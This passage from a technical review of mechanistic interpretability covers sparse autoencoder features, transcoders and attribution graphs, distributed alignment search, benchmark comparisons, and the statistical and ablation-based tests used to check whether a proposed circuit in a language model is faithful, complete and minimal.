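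The researchers first checked how much information each SAE lost by passing its reconstruction to the rest of the model without the error term. The average logit difference stayed close to normal in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. The SAEs in later layers raised it, but they also changed the model's other predictions considerably, as measured by KL divergence. The SAEs were therefore good enough for studying the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, but not for tracing the whole circuit through the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

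Hundreds of layer-5 features were active at the second "John" in at least one of 100 prompts. When the researchers zeroed them one at a time, only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2, and zeroing the reconstruction error had a minor effect by comparison. All three seem to respond to repeated names. Two matter when the name first appeared before "and" ("John and Mary … John"), and the third when it first appeared after "and" ("Mary and John … John"). All three come mainly from the same induction head, 5.5. Its attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases, so studying heads alone would not reveal the difference.

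The researchers then tested the idea without the SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. One set changed the names and added text before the sentence and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". About 93 per cent of the logit difference remained, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and only about 43 per cent remained. This second change should have had little effect if the model relied only on which name came first. This check is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the SAE dictionary or its labels.

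Features also helped to explain why the name movers attend where they do. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so writing both as sums of features gives a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (v_i · M w_j) + terms for errors and constants

Here f_i and v_i are the strengths and directions of the layer-5 features, and g_j and w_j are those of the residual-stream features at the name the head might attend to. The matrix M combines the weights of S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in this score across 100 prompts, while pairs involving an error term accounted for only about 15 per cent.

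These features lower attention to the second name when the prompt starts with "Mary and John", but raise it when the prompt starts with "John and Mary". The label "S-inhibition" is therefore only partly right, since the head sometimes works by increasing attention to the right answer, "Mary".

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe an activation at one place, but they don't explain how an MLP block turns its input into its output. A transcoder is trained to do that: it reads the block's input and predicts the output as a sum of a few features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

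a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) a(k)

JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. The vector a(l) contains the strengths of the features that read from layer l, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP block.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

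Substituting the transcoder for every MLP block gives a "replacement model". For the small model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, a researcher who used the replacement model unmodified would often be explaining an output that the original model did not give.

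To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the reconstruction errors back and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The adjusted version is guaranteed to give exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that it uses the same mechanism. The advantage is that every feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

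contribution of s to t = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of the earlier feature, and w(s→t) combines all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the active features, token embeddings, errors and possible outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take absolute values, scale each node's inputs so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence along all paths is

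B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose an output gets 60 per cent of its input from feature B and 10 per cent from feature A, and B gets half of its input from A. A's influence on the output is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", several routes run in parallel. Some features detect that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and activate another feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other features track the numbers' approximate size and promote answers in the right range. Together they produce 95. The individual rules resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had found in neurons, and the graph also shows how one rule feeds into another.

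### Checking a graph against the model

A graph describes the adjusted replacement model, so testing a claim about the original model requires intervening on the original. Ameisen and colleagues usually take a group of features with similar roles, set them to the negative of their normal strengths, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In the addition example, suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the route for the last digit but left the route for approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which would fit a 9 replacing the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact answers. The experiment is stronger evidence that the two routes are separate than it is for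 any account of the arithmetic inside them.

Across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. Making the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and in the original produced shifts with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A single step in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of steps.

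The interventions on particular examples were fairly lenient tests. The researchers changed several features at once, usually checked only the direction of the effect, and picked the range of layers where the effect was strongest. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the experiments couldn't reveal any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps, because a single feature can write to many layers. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path through the graph was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The graph from the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then a chain in which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, which made the graph easier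 to read but hid the chain.

The training penalty gives some reason to expect such shortcuts. Each active feature adds a term proportional to tanh(c‖W‖a), where W contains everything the feature writes across layers, a is its strength, and c is a constant. If c and a are both 1, the penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89 for one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, compared with a total of 1.52 for two features that each write one of those vectors. When the order of the steps matters, it makes sense to compare the graph with one from separate transcoders.

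In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were therefore chosen from these successes.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Freezing attention makes the graphs possible, but it removes some of what a researcher may want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The model did so because the word came after an earlier "Aunt", which is ordinary induction and can be detected by older methods based on heads. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to features active on the "B" in the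 list, but didn't show how the model identified option B as correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns in terms of interacting features and adding the results to attribution graphs. This is similar to the sum over feature pairs used for the name movers. One difficulty is the number of pairs, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for a single head. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some attention behaviour is spread over several heads, in which case studying heads one at a time could mislead.

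Errors can be just as serious. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled letters, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Unusual prompts are probably the worst case for a dictionary trained on ordinary text, but researchers have good reason to study them.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Haiku may answer a question about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compare the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and include the features that are active in either. A matched pair of prompts helps here for much the same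 reason as in activation patching.

Finally, each graph describes a single prompt. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. One remedy is to multiply the weight V between an earlier feature i and a later feature j by how strongly they occur together:

adjusted weight = V · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

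where E is the average over many texts. This removes irrelevant connections but creates another blind spot. If i always switches j off, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero even though the suppression is real.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a library for making attribution graphs on popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since worked together on replications and extensions, published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

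### Features at the wrong level of detail

An SAE or transcoder may split a concept into narrower features than the researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some. The features became more specific as the dictionary got larger.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for New York, another for Los Angeles, and a third that looks like a general feature for American cities in most examples but doesn't activate on those two.

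If five features each cover part of a concept, ablating one may have little effect even though the model relies heavily on the concept. A feature may also be inactive on a prompt where the model is using the concept, because a narrower feature is active instead. A smaller dictionary may have broader features, but it leaves out more of the model's computation. It's therefore hard to treat the features in any one dictionary as the model's basic units.

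Ameisen and colleagues handle feature splitting by grouping related features by hand. They say this takes a lot of work and probably loses information, and the result depends on the researcher's judgement. Others have proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to learn features at several levels of generality at once, and "meta-SAEs", which are used to look for relations between features after training. Such methods represent several levels of detail because there is no natural one to choose.

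Features can also be mislabelled. In the addition study, the researchers first labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" when it actually detected a 6 and a 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Concepts like refusal or dishonesty have no such complete list of cases, so a wrong label would be much harder to notice. Even a correct label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Ablating the feature on prompts chosen to separate the competing labels tests both the label and the feature's role in the model.

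### Learning a direction for a named variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a hypothesis about what the model computes and looks for directions that fit it. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis might be that the model keeps track of whether to carry a one. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Write down a simple causal model that contains the carry as a variable.
2. Choose two prompts, such as "17+25=" and "30+47=", and work out what the causal model would answer to the first if it used the second's carry. Normally 17 + 25 is 42, but without the carry the answer becomes 32.
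3. Choose a place in the language model and start with a few random directions at right angles to each other.
4. In the run on the first prompt, replace the part of the activation that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from the second.
5. Adjust the directions so that the language model gives the predicted answer, here 32, as often as possible over many such pairs. Then test them on new pairs.

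If the directions r₁, r₂ and so on have length 1, the replacement in step 4 is

x_new = x₁ + Σ_i [(x₂ − x₁) · r_i] r_i

where x₁ and x₂ are the activations on the two prompts. Take x₁ = (1, 1), x₂ = (6, 1) and a single direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The difference x₂ − x₁ is (5, 0), and its component along r is 3. The new vector is (1, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 3.4), which matches x₂ along r and x₁ at right angles to it.

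Training optimises the directions to make the intervention succeed, so a good score on the training pairs shows very little. Success on new pairs is better evidence, but a swap along learned directions can still work through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

### How SAE features compare with DAS

One track of the MIB benchmark tests how well different units match a named variable. For most tasks, the score is the share of swaps after which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the whole activation vector and with swapping only units selected by a trained mask. These units were ordinary coordinates of the vector, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or features from public SAEs.

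The table gives scores averaged over all layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows are methods from the shared task described earlier, and a dash means the team submitted no result.

| Units swapped | Position of the right choice | Carry in addition | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77% | 54% | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| Ordinary coordinates | 66% | 47% | 68% | 53% | 58% |
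| Principal components | 53% | 37% | 62% | 48% | 53% |
| SAE features | 58% | 38% | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 35% | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Shared task: DAS with tanh | – | 53% | 84% | 70% | 72% |
| Shared task: DAS with a small network | 81% | – | 83% | 70% | 72% |

DAS did best among the original methods, which is unsurprising because it builds its directions for the variable being tested. Comparing coordinates with SAE features is fairer, since the masks for both were learned from the same data. The SAE features did no better than the coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but in these tests they are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Failing to outperform them is therefore a worse result for SAEs than losing to MLP neurons would be.

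However, the benchmark tests how well methods find the units that represent a known variable. Marks and colleagues developed their method for cases where the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and they criticise supervised methods for requiring that knowledge at the outset. In GPT-2 small, for example, a dictionary's "and" features suggested a variable that earlier work had missed, and the researchers then tested it by other means. MIB's results are a reason to use DAS or plain coordinates for testing a hypothesis, but they don't measure how useful SAEs are for finding one.

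Mueller and colleagues also used the benchmark to locate two signals in the S-inhibition heads, the position and the identity of the repeated name. When they assigned each signal to whole heads, position fitted best with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity with head 8.10. Directions that DAS learned within the heads' outputs fitted better still, reducing the mean squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. The heads therefore separate the two signals to some extent, but a single head can carry some of both.

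No method produced convincing evidence of a carry variable. DAS averaged 54 per cent in Llama and reached 65 per cent in the best layer. All results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest the models may not have such a variable or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture. The evidence that models add numbers with many parallel heuristics makes the first explanation plausible.

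The only team in this track of the shared task tried to go beyond linear directions by passing the features through a nonlinear function, tanh, during training, either alone or with a small neural network. Both versions separated the attributes of cities much better than DAS, with the score for a city's country rising from 58 to 70 per cent. The small network added little to the gain from tanh alone.

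But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a flexible enough method can find potentially any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The added network could compute the variable itself from information in the activation, and the swap would then succeed even if the model never represents the variable in that form. A useful control would be to train the same method on a model that can't do the task. If it scored nearly as well there, the score would reflect the method's flexibility more than anything in the original model.

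## Testing whether the circuit is the right one

A search method returns a circuit whether or not the model has a compact mechanism for the task, much as a flexible enough alignment method can appear to find a variable that the model doesn't have. Researchers therefore have to test the finished circuit, and the several tests available often give conflicting results.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

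Let m(X) be the average logit difference when the units in X work normally and the researcher ablates everything else. M stands for all the units in the model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for no units at all. In the form that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives them, the two usual scores are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

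completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The name "completeness" is confusing, because a perfect circuit scores 0. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the whole model, −1 with everything ablated, 2.6 with everything except the circuit ablated, and 0.6 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and completeness is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. The circuit reproduces 90 per cent of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can still produce 40 per cent of it without the circuit.

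Minimality concerns whether the circuit contains anything it doesn't need. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure the effect of removing one connection e as

δ(e) = average over prompts of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

where s is the circuit's score on a prompt. The absolute values prevent cancellation between prompts.

These three aims can conflict in a model with backups. Suppose that head A or head B alone can produce the full logit difference of 4, and that removing both reduces it to 0.

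| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Effect of removing one head from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No circuit passes all three tests. A alone is faithful and minimal but leaves out the backup, while the pair is complete but appears not to be minimal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their minimality test by removing other heads first, so that removing a backup could then affect the result. Without that step, a circuit may fail the test just because the model has redundant parts.

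### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores tests what a unit or connection carries. A researcher might claim that a head passes on whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and the circuit would be just as faithful if the head passed on the subject itself. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests such claims path by path:

1. Write the model out so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the prompt, as in the expanded form that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use.
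2. State what each path carries according to the hypothesis.
3. Replace each path's copy with a random prompt that agrees with the original on that property. If the hypothesis says that a path carries nothing relevant, any prompt will do.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour survives, averaged over many such replacements.

If a path carries only the number of the main subject, replacing its value on "The athlete that the managers like" with its value on "The pilot that the teachers like" should not change the model's preference for "does" over "do". If the preference shrinks after the swap, the path also carries something else that the model uses. The earlier test of the "and" signal in the indirect-object circuit likewise kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" and changed other details.

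Causal scrubbing detects hypotheses that leave something out, but it is poor at detecting those that include too much. If the hypothesis is that a path carries the entire sentence, the only permitted replacement is the same sentence, so nothing changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the method rigorous but often intractable, because there are so many paths.

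### How far the score depends on the ablation

Most studies therefore rely on faithfulness, and Miller and colleagues show how much that score depends on the measurement method. They list six choices: the size of the units; whether to ablate units, connections or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; the direction of patching; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies they compared made all the same choices.

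They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87 per cent by replacing the heads outside it with average values.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace with values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
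| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the repeated person first | Higher |

Ablating individual connections at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best. It gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

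The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75 + 200) / 2 = 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

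The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably where the model's own logit difference was close to zero. This supports Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' warning about averages, so the results should also include the spread.

Miller and colleagues used Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from known programs, to test whether some of these choices are mistakes. One program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Patching from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three search methods that patch from other prompts had seemed to make errors on this model because the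 "correct" circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that fits patching as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only once the researcher has also chosen the ablation and the measure. For the name task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include how GPT-2 determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should cover only how it determines which name. A researcher moving from heads to neurons therefore needs to keep the same ablation, or the task will change along with the size of the units.

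### Formal tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score of 87 per cent also needs a standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues provide one by turning the three criteria into statistical tests. In the strict versions:

- The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on roughly half of the prompts, with anything from 40 to 60 per cent allowed (equivalence).
- After the researcher knocks out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores (independence).
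- Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one (minimality). To find out how much a useless one matters, the researchers added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new connections, up to 10,000 times. They then checked whether each real connection had a larger effect than 90 per cent of these.

The tests were applied to six circuits. Two come from Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known. Another of the six, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

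| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit scores below the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without much loss of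 faithfulness.

In a looser test, the researchers compared each circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30 per cent. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal.

Surprisingly, for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the circuit by patching in activations from the corrupted prompt did more damage than patching the entire model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. One possible reason is that patching everything makes the model process the corrupted prompt normally, while patching only the circuit mixes two prompts. Whatever the reason, a large drop after removing a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is the right one until the researcher has compared it with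 other removals.

### Whether a circuit recurs, and whether it belongs to one task

The comparisons so far use random circuits. A harder test is to compare the circuit with one for a different task, since the units that matter for addition might matter for every task. Li and Subramani do this for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. Their five models are two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

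For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the units with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10 per cent. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They then measured how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average over examples of |task circuit ∩ example circuit| / |example circuit|

If an example circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that example is 87.5 per cent.

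To find out whether the task circuit matters, they set its units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Removing that much of a model would do some harm whatever the units were, so they also removed a control set, drawn at random from outside the circuit and matched to it in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. The comparison gives

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

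The specificity gap is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average damage to that task from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the others lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
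|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur across examples but barely differ between tasks, whereas neuron circuits differ between tasks but recur much less across examples. The low reuse of neurons isn't pure noise, because some neurons appear in at least half of the examples, and practically none would if each example's neurons were a random tenth of the total. However, effectively no neurons appear in at least 85 per cent of examples.

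The component circuits overlap mainly because of their MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, an example circuit from EAP-IG contains on average 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Zeroing that many blocks would probably ruin any task, so any gap would be small. The control is also undermined because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a matching set. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, none remain. The 0.56 for necessity may therefore partly reflect a comparison of MLP blocks with heads.

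In the Gemma models, RelP circuits contain fewer MLP blocks and the gap rises to 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap stays between −1.0 and 1.1. So the finding that component circuits aren't specific holds for both methods in Llama and Qwen, but depends on the method in Gemma.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components used by only one of two tasks are specific to that task. For each pair of tasks, they took the components that appear in every example's circuit and removed the shared and unshared ones separately. Removing the shared ones usually did the most damage. Removing a task's exclusive components generally hurt other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

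Subtracting one task's component circuit from another's therefore doesn't reliably isolate what is special about a task. The neuron results suggest looking inside the shared MLP blocks instead, because different tasks use different neurons there. This is a good reason to refine further, but it doesn't make the neuron circuit a better description of the whole task.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in all six task circuits that EAP-IG finds. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose components could help models generalise. If so, the overlap between circuits would reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the search.

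### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of search method made a surprisingly large difference to which components ended up in the circuit. Li and Subramani measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number of distinct units across both. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the component level, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For two circuits of 24 components each, these overlaps mean about 9 and 17 shared components.

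Whether a component appears in a circuit may depend more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG favours MLP blocks on every task, which raises the overlap between tasks and lowers its agreement with RelP. A researcher who compares two tasks should therefore use the same method for both. For a claim about one task, the components that both methods find are the safest to refine first. A component that only one method finds could still be real, and patching it directly is a better test than counting how many methods find it.

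The choice of ablation mattered less in this study. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the component gaps were 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP, and the neuron gaps were 36.1 and 30.7. The contrast between components and neurons was, if anything, clearer.

### The same tests on SAE features

Li and Subramani found that SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons but much less stable than components. They used public SAEs for the residual stream and held the reconstruction errors fixed. Average reuse under EAP-IG was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent on every task for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. The specificity gaps for features and neurons were nearly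 equal, at 28.3 and 29.7 per cent of normal accuracy.

The feature circuits' one clear advantage was that they were smaller. The average feature circuit for a task contained 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. That makes labelling easier, but an SAE feature draws on everything in the residual stream at its layer, while a neuron belongs to a single MLP block.

The name task shows how averaging over examples can hide the mechanism. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. So when a neuron or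 feature circuit seems to have no effect, the next step is to test the circuits of individual prompts before concluding that the units don't matter.

Larger dictionaries might split features more finely and so reduce reuse. With four times as many features, reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on the third. The paper calls the SAE evidence preliminary, because it covers one model and feature quality varies. None of the tasks requires several steps or a long answer, and larger models might have circuits that are both stable and specific.

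### Directions that work by accident

Learning a direction instead of choosing a unit, for instance with DAS, can mislead researchers in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction to do the task.

Suppose the activations of an MLP block have two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 on every natural prompt. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching the whole vector from A into B gives (1, 0), and the answer doesn't change because the second coordinate is still 0.

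Now patch only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patched vector is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

This vector is perpendicular to both natural activations. Its second coordinate is 1, so the answer changes. The diagonal differs between the prompts because of the first coordinate and affects the answer because of the second, though neither coordinate does both. It activates the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues describe.

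MLP blocks have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' work suggests that this layer contributes very little. They also found a direction elsewhere that carries the same information and passes further tests of its role, so they don't reject the method altogether. They think directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

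They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. An edit could therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked at layers where causal tracing showed little effect.

The main check is to split v into the part that the down-projection maps to zero and the part that it doesn't, then patch along only the second part. In the example, the second part points along (0, 1), a direction in which the two prompts don't differ, so the effect vanishes.

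Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling the result an "illusion", because a good direction can fail this check. Their example is a network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x) and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the signal travels through the third unit. Patching along (0, 0, 1) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part alone gives only 1.8.

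That result depends on whether the researcher first rescales the remaining part to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger, but the output is then 5 again. The output is also 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, so the rescaled check accepts both directions. The network is too simple to settle the question, because with a single output number only one direction can affect the output. In a real MLP block, the check can give a useful warning, but its result isn't conclusive.

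Wu and colleagues' stronger argument is that patching along the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layers failed to find anything. It produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer.

Both sides' arguments support reporting how often the answer changes as well as the logit difference. It also helps to patch the whole component. If patching the whole component has no effect but patching a direction inside it does, either two parts of the component normally cancel each other or the patch has activated something dormant. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is generally unlikely, since it would require nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain such a pair. Liu and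 Chen's test, which forces later neurons back into their natural range, can help distinguish the two cases.

### When several circuits fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. The two heads that can replace each other show that faithfulness and minimality are not enough to identify a single circuit, because A alone and B alone score equally well on both criteria. Requiring completeness rules out both single-head circuits and leaves the pair.

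It's harder to tell which explanation is right when two of them describe the same units. Wu and colleagues note that a network which computes x − x + x copies its input, and they consider two different descriptions of how it does so to be valid accounts of the same computation. On this view, finding a second explanation doesn't necessarily refute the first, although the two may predict different results when a researcher intervenes on only one of the terms.

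Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good validation score doesn't identify a mechanism without further assumptions. Identifying one by activation patching requires assuming, among other things, that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating its assumptions. They chose those papers by hand, and their larger check of 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what the main texts contain. Their argument doesn't depend on these counts, and each of the three assumptions has failed in at least one of the cases above.

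If the aim is only to control the model, it matters less that several circuits fit the evidence, since any circuit that allows reliable control will do. To learn how the model normally produces the behaviour, a researcher has to look for prompts or interventions where the rival circuits lead to different predictions.

### A short list of controls

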